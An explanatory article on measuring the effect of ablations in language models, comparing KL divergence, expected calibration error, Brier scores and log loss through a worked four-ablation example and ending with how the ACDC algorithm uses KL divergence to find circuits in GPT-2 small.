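# KL divergence, calibration error and the Brier score as measures of what an ablation does to a language model

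## Ablations and the scores used to judge them

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher switches off part of a neural network and compares its output before and after. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, ablate parts of language models to find out what those parts do. They often measure the effect by accuracy, the share of questions that the model still answers correctly, or by a score made for one task. But a language model produces a probability for every possible next word, and these scores use little of that information. Three other measures use more of it. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the ablated model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how well a model's confidence matches its rate of success. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier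 proposed in 1950, measures the squared distance between the probabilities and the actual outcome.

### From a prompt to probabilities

A language model predicts how a text, called the prompt, continues. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts typical vocabularies at about 32,000 to 256,000 entries.

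Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so the running total at each position (the "residual stream") includes every layer's output.

Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers make these contributions. Attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", a head can carry the name Anna from the start of the sentence to the end, where the model uses it to predict the next word. MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number that sets how strongly it adds its own fixed pattern to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019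 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models of two to four billion parameters, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A good model will put most of its probability on "Anna", some on "Tom" and the rest on tens of thousands of other tokens.

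### Switching a component off

Later layers still need a value where the component's output used to be, so the researcher substitutes one that carries no information about the current prompt. Zero ablation substitutes zero. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) averaged over 20,000. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different prompt. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the change carries through every later layer.

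The choice of substitute value matters a good deal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for most components, and it may be a value that the later layers never received in training. A resampled value is realistic but wrong for the sentence. It may encode the name Peter, and the model may then answer as if Peter were at the table. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information. They ablated the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The average KL divergence from the original output was 0.058 for zero ablation, 0.041 for mean ablation and 0.056 for resample ablation. When they searched for the constant that did the least damage, the average fell to 0.0035. If they are right, most of the divergence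 under the usual methods in this experiment came from the substitute value rather than the missing information.

### Necessary and sufficient

Researchers ablate a component on its own to test whether it is necessary, or ablate everything except a group of components to test whether that group is sufficient. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits on both tests using one scale, where 1 is the full model's score and 0 is the score with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on its own (faithfulness), and the model scores 0 without it (completeness).

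A component can pass a test of necessity and still fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. An AND gate needs both A and B, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. In an OR gate, either input is enough. Removing A alone changes nothing because B still produces the output, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Real models contain similar backups, such as some attention heads that take over a function only after researchers ablate the heads that normally perform it. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

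A large effect is also ambiguous, because removing almost any sizeable part of a model does harm. The usual safeguard is a random control. Li and Subramani ablated the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types and counted only the damage beyond what this caused. Ablating most of their circuits of attention heads and MLP layers did more damage than the control. But accuracy on a task fell about as much when they ablated the circuit for a different task, so the comparison showed that the components were important but not that they were specific to the task.

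### Scores built on the right answer

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first, so it changes only when a right answer gains or loses first place. If an ablation cuts the probability of the right answer, "Anna", from 0.95 to 0.40 and no other token rises above 0.40, accuracy does not change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can make a component that contributes to the answer look unimportant, and can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change which answer ranks first.

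The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Anna" minus "Tom". Because of the softmax, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average of about 3.5 on a two-name task of this kind, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The score can take any value, positive or negative. Where scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this one most, partly because components add to logits more or less directly. However, it leaves out every other token, and it can rise just because the wrong answer's logit has fallen.

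Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true answer, averaged over prompts. It ranges from 0 to infinity. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a probability of 0.5 on the true answer gives a loss of 0.693 nats.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it can be computed without knowing the right answer. It is the sum of −P(x) ln P(x) over all tokens x, which is 0 if one token has all the probability and 10.4 nats if 32,000 tokens share it equally. Low entropy means that the model favours few tokens, which may be the wrong ones.

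### KL divergence and its direction

Let P be the clean distribution, the probabilities from the untouched model, and Q the ablated distribution for the same prompt. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum over all tokens x. Each term is the log ratio of clean to ablated probability, weighted by the clean probability. The result runs from 0 to infinity, again in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*.

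Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence. If P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5) over two tokens, KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.368 nats, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.511 nats.

Ablation studies commonly measure KL divergence from clean to ablated, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) do in *Copy Suppression*. In that direction, the clean probabilities weight the log ratios, which grow without limit as an ablated probability approaches zero. The divergence is therefore large when the ablated model rules out a token to which the clean model gave a real chance. Suppose P is still (0.9, 0.1) and the ablated model gives (0.999, 0.001). The ablated model favours the same token with more confidence, yet the divergence is 0.367 nats, almost exactly what it would be if the ablated model gave an even split. The reverse direction would give only 0.100. If the 0.001 went to zero, the clean-to-ablated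 divergence would be infinite.

Li and Janson give a more extreme example, in which the clean model is certain of one of two labels. An ablation that deletes the deciding information should leave the probability split evenly between the labels, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An ablation that replaces that information with information from an input with the other label puts all the probability on the wrong label, which makes the divergence infinite. A mean over many prompts can therefore come mostly from a few in which the ablated model gives almost no probability to an output that the clean model gave substantial probability. The opposite error adds much less, with a divergence of only about 0.01 nats when the ablated model moves one per cent of its probability to tokens the clean model had excluded.

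### Expected calibration error

The confidence of an answer is the probability that the model gives to the answer it ranks first. A well-calibrated model that answers 100 questions with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 should get 70 to 80 of them right. To compute the ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, normally of equal width, and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. The gaps are then averaged, with each bin counting in proportion to its number of answers:

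ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The ECE has no units and ranges from 0 (best) to 1. Because of the absolute value, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The number of bins is a convention that varies between sources. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 as the usual number, while *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives 10. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.62, of which 36 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.68, of which 29 are right. Ten bins put all 100 answers together, with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.65, so the ECE is zero. Fifteen bins separate the two groups, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10. When bins hold few answers, chance also adds to the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

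### Two Brier scores

Two different quantities go by this name. The top-label Brier score uses only the first-ranked answer. It is the mean of (confidence − correct)², where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it runs from 0 to 1. The multiclass Brier score uses every possible answer:

Σ ( p_k − y_k )²

summed over the answers k and averaged over prompts, where y_k is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2. Both are pure numbers, lower is better, and both combine calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

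If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is true, the top-label score is 0.09 and the multiclass score is 0.14. If the second is true, the scores are 0.49 and 1.14. Splitting the remaining 0.3 differently between the other two options would change the multiclass score in the second case but not the top-label score. With only two options, the multiclass score is double the top-label score. Some work reverses the scale so that higher is better. Shao and colleagues, for example, use 1 minus the multiclass score.

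### Compared with the clean model or with the truth

KL divergence compares the ablated model's predictions with the clean model's. It needs no right answers, so it works on any text. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which set single entries of the models' internal vectors to zero, used it instead of accuracy because the aim was to measure how much the predictions changed. ECE and the Brier score compare one model's predictions with the right answers, so a researcher has to compute them before and after the ablation to learn what it did.

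KL divergence does not show whether an ablation made a model's predictions better or worse. For example, a clean model might give two answers a probability of 0.5 each. One ablation changes these probabilities to (0.9, 0.1), and another changes them to (0.1, 0.9). The divergence is 0.511 nats in both cases. If the first answer is right, the first ablation lowers log loss from 0.693 to 0.105, while the second raises it to 2.303.

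KL divergence doesn't distinguish changes that improve a model's performance from changes that worsen it, and this can be useful for judging circuits. Some components lower a model's score on a task, so a circuit that omits them may outscore the full model while misrepresenting how it works. Li and Janson observe that no circuit can beat the full model on KL divergence to that same model. Heimersheim and Nanda see a drawback in that the measure also picks up a lot of variation that nobody cares about.

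### What has to stand beside the number

Studies differ in the token positions they score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) measures accuracy at a single answer position. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) averages KL divergence over every token of a response, and feeds the ablated model the clean model's words so that both continue the same text. The positions the researcher ablates also matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found circuit scores highly sensitive to such choices.

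The scores also depend on which tokens the researcher includes. Suppose the clean model gives "Anna" 0.72 and "Tom" 0.08, and the ablated model gives them 0.09 and 0.01. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary is at least 1.36 nats. If the researcher keeps only the two names and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, both models give "Anna" 0.9 and "Tom" 0.1, and the divergence is zero. Rescaling also raises the clean model's confidence from 0.72 to 0.9, which changes its ECE and Brier score.

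A report should state the number of bins for an ECE, the form of a Brier score, and both the direction of a KL divergence and how it was combined across prompts. The mean divergence can be small even when the divergence on a few prompts is very large. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for those prompts by resample-ablating everything outside a circuit and taking the maximum and the high percentiles of the divergence.

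## A worked example of four ablations scored in every way

In this invented example, a clean model answers 100 questions with four options each. On 50 easy questions its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right. On the other 50, which are hard, its confidence is 0.5 and it gets 25 right. The remaining probability is split equally among the other three options, so each has 0.033 on an easy question and 0.167 on a hard one. When the model is wrong, the right answer is equally likely to be any of those three.

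Four ablations damage this model in different ways:

- A keeps every answer but raises confidence to 0.98 on the easy questions and 0.8 on the hard ones.
- B keeps every answer and sets confidence to 0.7 on all of them.
- C gives every option a probability of 0.25.
- D puts 0.9 on an option picked at random.

In A, B and D, the other three options again share the remaining probability. No option ranks first in C, so we assume a random pick breaks the tie. The figures for C and D are averages over those random picks.

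| | Clean | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean KL from clean (nats) | 0 | 0.154 | 0.102 | 0.548 | 1.739 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Top-label Brier | 0.170 | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Multiclass Brier | 0.427 | 0.491 | 0.480 | 0.750 | 1.313 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.839 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 1.386 | 2.577 |

### How the numbers arise

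To compute the KL divergence of A, we can treat the three lower options as one, because each model splits its remaining probability equally among them. An easy question contributes 0.9 ln(0.9/0.98) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.02), or 0.084 nats. A hard question contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.223 nats. The mean is 0.154 nats.

On an easy question, D's random option matches the clean model's answer a quarter of the time, and the divergence is then zero. Otherwise two options swap probabilities of 0.9 and 0.033, which gives a divergence of (0.9 − 0.033) ln 27, or 2.856 nats. Easy questions therefore average 2.142 nats. Hard questions average 1.335, and the overall mean is 1.739.

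The ECE of A is half of |0.90 − 0.98| plus half of |0.50 − 0.80|, or 0.19. The clean model's top-label Brier score is 0.170, the mean of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for easy questions and 0.25 for hard ones. B's multiclass Brier score is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12 for a right answer and 0.7² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.1² = 1.32 for a wrong one. With 70 per cent of answers right, the average is 0.480.

The clean model, A and B have the same accuracy, and the clean model, B and C have the same ECE. The top-label Brier score gives all five models different values but ranks C, which has no information about any question, ahead of both A and B. The clean model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but its score is not zero, because perfect probabilities give a Brier score of zero only when every outcome is certain. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the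 belief that a perfect model scores zero among the common mistakes.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and it explains most of what looks odd in the table. For the top-label score the derivation is short. Take all the answers given with the same confidence c, and let r be the share of them that are right. Their mean squared error is

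r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r)

The reliability term is the average of (c − r)² over all answers. It is zero if confidence matches accuracy at every level, so a low value is good, despite the name. The term r(1 − r) remains even when confidence matches accuracy exactly.

Now let a be the accuracy over all answers. Since r averages to a, the average of r(1 − r) equals a(1 − a) minus the average of (r − a)². This is an instance of the law of total variance, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses for the same step. The result is

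Brier = mean of (c − r)² − mean of (r − a)² + a(1 − a)

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution is large if answers given with high confidence are right much more often than answers given with low confidence. In the clean model, accuracy is 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, each 0.2 away from the overall 0.7, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04.

| | Clean | A | B | C | D |
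|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0482 | 0 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| Resolution | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Top-label Brier | 0.1700 | 0.2182 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 | 0.6100 |

A keeps all of the clean model's resolution because its confidence still separates the easy questions from the hard ones. B has an ECE of zero but no resolution. Its confidence of 0.7 matches its average accuracy, but no longer shows which answers are more likely to be right.

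Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the same three terms are also differences between scores. Recalibrating A by replacing 0.98 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.5 lowers its score from 0.2182 to 0.1700, and this fall of 0.0482 is the reliability term. A constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy, which is what ablation B produces, scores 0.2100, and this is the uncertainty term. The recalibrated A scores 0.0400 lower than the constant forecast, and this difference is the resolution term.

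According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have a Brier score below its uncertainty term. A fails this test because its reliability error is larger than its resolution. Someone who used A's confidence unadjusted would do slightly worse than someone who assumed 0.7 every time. Recalibration would recover the information still in A's confidence, but it can't do this for B.

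Resolution has its own limitation, because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that has the highest possible resolution even though its predictions are all exactly backwards. In this example, if an ablation swapped the two levels of confidence, so that easy questions got 0.5 and hard ones 0.9, resolution would stay at 0.04. Only the reliability term, at 0.16, would show the problem.

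The three parts add up exactly here because each bin contains a single confidence value. Real confidences vary within a bin, which makes the sum slightly off. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten bins and found gaps of 0.003 to 0.006 for verbalized confidence, which varied widely within bins. For a probe, a small classifier that reads confidence from a model's internal vectors, the gap was no more than 0.001. Siegert explains that putting bin averages into the formula amounts to scoring a different set of forecasts, and that computing the terms as score differences removes the gap. Making the bins very narrow doesn't solve the problem, because with one answer in each bin, every r is 0 or 1 and resolution reaches its maximum whatever the confidences are.

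Something close to B occurs in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, with a base rate of 0.28. With ten bins, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.033, while a measure based on how often ten sampled answers agreed had a worse ECE of 0.068. But the agreement measure had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the base rate, and in nine of the ten experimental settings it never rose above 0.50.

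### Why C beats B

B and C both have zero reliability error and zero resolution, so the difference between their top-label scores comes entirely from the uncertainty term. As *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) notes, that term depends only on accuracy when the outcome is whether an answer is right. For accuracy a, it equals a(1 − a), which peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all or none are. The term is 0.21 for B, whose accuracy is 0.70, and 0.1875 for C, whose accuracy is 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own answers, uses 0.1875 as its baseline for random guessing.

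The top-label Brier score measures how well a model's confidence predicts whether its top answer is right, so a model that is usually wrong can still score well if its confidence is low. This problem gets worse with more options. A model that gives each of ten options a probability of 0.1 has a top-label Brier score of 0.09, which would beat even the clean model in this example.

An ablation can change the model's answers, and with them the outcomes that its confidence has to predict. Top-label Brier scores from before and after an ablation can therefore be safely compared only if accuracy has stayed about the same. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because a forecast does not change whether it rains, so they all face the same outcomes and the same uncertainty term.

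One possible correction is a skill score, which *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes as the improvement over a reference Brier value. If the reference is each model's own uncertainty term and the improvement is divided by it, the clean model scores 0.19, B and C score 0, A scores −0.04 and D scores −2.25. C no longer beats B, but the two tie even though B gets 70 questions right and C gets 25.

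Adding accuracy back in works better. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies a training reward that combines correctness with a Brier penalty on confidence. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. With a log penalty instead, the expected reward falls over some range as p rises. In this example, accuracy minus the top-label Brier score is 0.53 for the clean model, 0.49 for B, 0.48 for A, 0.06 for C and −0.36 for D.

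The multiclass Brier score avoids the difficulty without any correction, because its outcome is which option is right, and an ablation can't change that. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the three-part split to outcomes with more than two values. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) sets out the general form, in which the uncertainty term depends only on the distribution of outcomes. If each of the four options is right equally often, the term is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 for all five models.

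C scores 0.75, as a model with no information should. B scores 0.48, because it has a resolution of 0.27 on this definition. The option it favours is right 70 per cent of the time, instead of the 25 per cent expected by chance, and each of the others is right 10 per cent of the time. B's confidence no longer shows which of its answers are doubtful, but B still favours the right option on most questions, and only the multiclass form of the score rewards it for that.

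### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) calls a rule proper if forecasting the true probability gives the smallest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a larger one.

The Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only when q = p. Log loss is also strictly proper, because its expected value is a constant plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the forecast.

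A plausible scoring rule can reward overconfidence. Shao and colleagues give the example of scoring a model by the probability it assigned to what happened. If an event occurs 70 per cent of the time, an honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.70. Accuracy neither rewards nor penalises overconfidence, which is why ablation A has the same accuracy as the clean model.

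The two strictly proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize extreme errors. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes the log score as unbounded and the Brier score as bounded. Suppose ablation A raised confidence on the easy questions to 0.9999 instead of 0.98. The KL divergence on those questions would rise from 0.084 to 0.596 nats, and log loss would rise by the same amount. The top-label Brier score would rise only from 0.096 to 0.100, so log loss is the better measure if near-certainty in wrong answers matters.

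Ablation B discards real information but keeps a perfect ECE, which shows that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes how to reach an ECE of zero in general, by reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence for every input, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can reach zero while ignoring its input. Giovannotti (2022), in *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn-ABERS Predictors*, gives the example of a spam filter that is well calibrated but almost useless because it assigns a probability of 0.5 to every message when half of them are spam.

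With a limited number of questions, ECE can even be lower for B, the uninformative model, than for the clean model. Suppose each of the clean model's answers is right with probability equal to its confidence. The numbers of right answers in its two bins will then vary between sets of 100 questions and will rarely be exactly 45 and 25. The clean model's ECE will average about 0.045, and B's about 0.033, because all 100 of B's answers fall in one bin and more of the chance errors cancel. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that predicting the base rate lowers the error on all previously known calibration measures.

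A high ECE still indicates a real fault, as it does for D (0.65) and A (0.19), but a low ECE needs support from another measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) prefers the calibration part of a proper score, which for the Brier score is the reliability term. That term is also zero for B and C, so it cannot replace resolution.

### When KL divergence equals the rise in log loss

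Subtracting the clean model's log loss of 0.839 from each ablation's log loss in the first table gives 0.154 for A, 0.102 for B, 0.548 for C and 1.739 for D. These equal the KL divergences, apart from small rounding differences. The match needs explaining because log loss depends on the right answers and KL divergence doesn't use them.

Let P be the clean distribution for a prompt, Q the ablated one and R the true probabilities of the possible answers. The expected log loss is −Σ R(x) ln P(x) for the clean model and −Σ R(x) ln Q(x) for the ablated one. The ablation therefore raises it by

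Σ R(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is the same sum with P(x) in place of R(x). The two agree for every possible ablation only if R = P, that is, if the labels follow the clean model's own probabilities. The example satisfies this condition by construction. When R = P, the expected rise in the multiclass Brier score is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))², which for A is 0.0085 on an easy question and 0.12 on a hard one.

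If the condition fails, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the clean model is overconfident and gets only 35 of the 50 easy questions right. B's confidence of 0.7 now matches the accuracy on those questions. Its KL divergence from the clean model on them is still 0.116 nats, because neither distribution has changed, but its log loss is 0.940, lower than the clean model's 1.094.

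Good calibration alone does not guarantee that the mean divergence matches the rise in log loss either. On the hard questions, the clean model is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.5 on every answer. If an ablation raised that to 0.8 on the 25 right answers and lowered it to 0.4 on the 25 wrong ones, the mean divergence would be 0.122 nats, but log loss would fall by 0.326. Log loss would fall because the ablated model is more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

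Li and Janson discuss using the clean model's probabilities as a practical choice. A text normally supplies only one actual next token for each prompt, which is little evidence about the whole distribution R, whereas the clean model supplies a full set of probabilities. If those are close to the true probabilities, KL divergence estimates the rise in log loss from far fewer prompts. Li and Janson warn that this assumption may be unreasonable. Larger models have a cross-entropy more than 1 lower than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's probabilities must be at least that far from the true ones. That error is large compared with the average divergences of under 0.06 nats that they measured for single components. In an experiment on GPT-2, KL divergence is therefore evidence that the ablation changed the model's predictions, but any claim about lost performance needs log loss on real labels.

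### Changing confidence alone with temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T before the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one, which is the form Shao and colleagues use. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the top answer and accuracy stay the same. Temperature scaling is therefore a clean model of an ablation that affects only confidence.

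Setting T = 0.5 squares the clean model's probabilities and rescales them. Confidence becomes 0.996 on easy questions and 0.75 on hard ones. The KL divergence is 0.186 nats and the ECE is 0.173, while accuracy and resolution don't change. Applying T = 2 to the new distribution restores the original exactly.

Ablation A is similar, but no single temperature produces it. Raising 0.9 to 0.98 takes a T of 0.66, and raising 0.5 to 0.8 takes a T of 0.44. Reproducing B would take a T of 1.69 on the easy questions, to lower confidence, and a T of 0.56 on the hard ones, to raise it. In this example a single temperature always leaves the easy questions with higher confidence than the hard ones, so it can't destroy the resolution as B does. This suggests testing real ablations by fitting one temperature to the ablated model on a separate set of questions, applying it, and measuring how much of the damage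 remains. A uniform change of confidence can't account for the remaining damage.

Two changes to a model can produce nearly the same KL divergence but very different accuracy and calibration error. Raising the clean model's temperature to T = 100 lowers its confidence to 0.256 on easy questions and 0.252 on hard ones. The KL divergence is 0.536 nats, close to C's 0.548. The model still faintly favors the same options, so it still gets 70 questions right, but it is now badly underconfident and its ECE is 0.446. C's distribution is nearly identical but doesn't preserve that ranking, so its accuracy is 0.25 and its ECE is zero.

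### The pattern for each kind of damage

A change in confidence like A's leaves accuracy and resolution unchanged and raises the reliability term. Entropy shows the direction of the change. Here mean entropy falls from 0.84 nats in the clean model to 0.42 in the ablated one, so the ablation made the model more confident.

The damage in B is the easiest to miss because accuracy and ECE don't change. It shows up as a fall in resolution, together with a KL divergence above zero. Log loss and the multiclass Brier score also rise, but they rise for A too, so they can't identify the damage without the three-part split.

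When an ablation removes the model's knowledge and leaves it suitably unsure, as in C, accuracy drops to chance while ECE stays near zero. With four options, entropy and log loss both approach ln 4, or 1.386 nats, and the multiclass Brier score approaches 0.75. The top-label Brier score is unsuitable here because it may look better than it does after a milder ablation.

D is overconfident guessing, which some ablations of attention heads and layers also produce on real multiple-choice questions. Accuracy is at chance, as in C, but ECE is large and both Brier scores are far worse than those of a uniform guess. D's entropy is 0.43 nats, nearly the same as A's, so low entropy cannot distinguish a model that has become overconfident in good answers from one that is confident in random ones, but accuracy can.

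An average can also hide a mix of damaged and undamaged questions. If D's damage affected a random 31.5 per cent of the questions and left the rest unchanged, the mean KL divergence would be 0.548 nats, the same as in C. Accuracy would be 0.56 instead of 0.25, and a plot of the divergence for each question would show many values at zero and a cluster above 1.5.

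## Choosing circuit edges by KL divergence in GPT-2

Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand, ablating one component after another and tracing the effects back from the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), uses KL divergence to decide which connections in a model belong to a circuit. They did much of their testing on GPT-2 small, where they could compare the results with circuits that others had already mapped.

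### Two tasks with known circuits

A typical prompt in the indirect-object task is "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The manual circuit for this task contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice, others pass this information on, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes two "negative name movers", which make the right answer less likely.

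The greater-than task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any two-digit number above 17 is a valid continuation. The usual score is the total probability of the valid numbers minus that of the invalid ones. In the circuit found by hand, attention heads carry the starting year forward and late MLP layers raise the probability of larger numbers.

ACDC normally uses resample ablation, so each clean prompt needs a corrupted prompt to supply replacement values. For the indirect-object task, the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the shop. Charlie gave a drink to". For the greater-than task, the corrupted prompt has a starting year ending in 01, which rules out almost no continuations.

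### How the algorithm removes edges

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. Every component can affect any later one through the residual stream, and each such connection is an edge. Each head has query, key and value inputs, and counting these separately gives GPT-2 small 32,923 edges.

Ablating an edge is more selective than ablating a component. Ablating the edge from head A to head B gives B the output that A produced on the corrupted prompt, while other components still receive A's output from the current run.

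The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Run the full model on the clean prompts and store its output probabilities. Run it on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start with the complete graph, at the output node.
3. Ablate one edge that enters the node, and compute the KL divergence from the clean to the ablated distribution, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge ablated for the rest of the run. Otherwise restore it.
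5. After testing every edge into the node, move to the next node back and repeat.

The edges that ACDC keeps form the circuit. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and earlier removals have brought the divergence to 0.20. If ablating the next edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the rise is below τ, so ACDC removes the edge and measures the next change from 0.23. If ablating the following edge would raise the divergence to 0.29, the rise is 0.06, so ACDC keeps that edge. ACDC also removes an edge if ablating it lowers the divergence.

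The threshold limits the damage at each step but not the total. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC with a threshold of 0.00025 on Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters. The finished circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold. Rounding errors in the scores can also matter at this scale.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the result. Two edges that carry the same information act like the OR gate described earlier, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers first, and in one of their experiments the order changed the result.

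### How well it recovered the known circuits

On 50 indirect-object prompts with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found a circuit with nine heads, all of which belong to the manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine heads are sufficient for the task, but the run missed both negative name movers. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 recovered them, but the resulting circuit kept 443 edges and included several heads not in the manual circuit.

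Those extra heads are not necessarily mistakes, because the manual circuit is incomplete. Its logit difference is 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and its KL divergence from the full model is 0.44. Conmy and colleagues accept that circuits mapped by people probably include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

To compare methods across many thresholds, they nevertheless counted an edge as correct if the manual circuit contained it. For each threshold, they plotted the share of correct edges that ACDC kept against the share of incorrect edges that it kept. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random selection.

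The table below compares KL divergence with the score that earlier researchers used for each task. That score is the logit difference for the indirect-object and docstring tasks, and the probability difference for the greater-than task. In the docstring task, a four-layer model has to name the next argument in the description of a Python function.

| Area under the curve for ACDC | KL, resample ablation | Task score, resample ablation | KL, zero ablation | Task score, zero ablation |
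|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |

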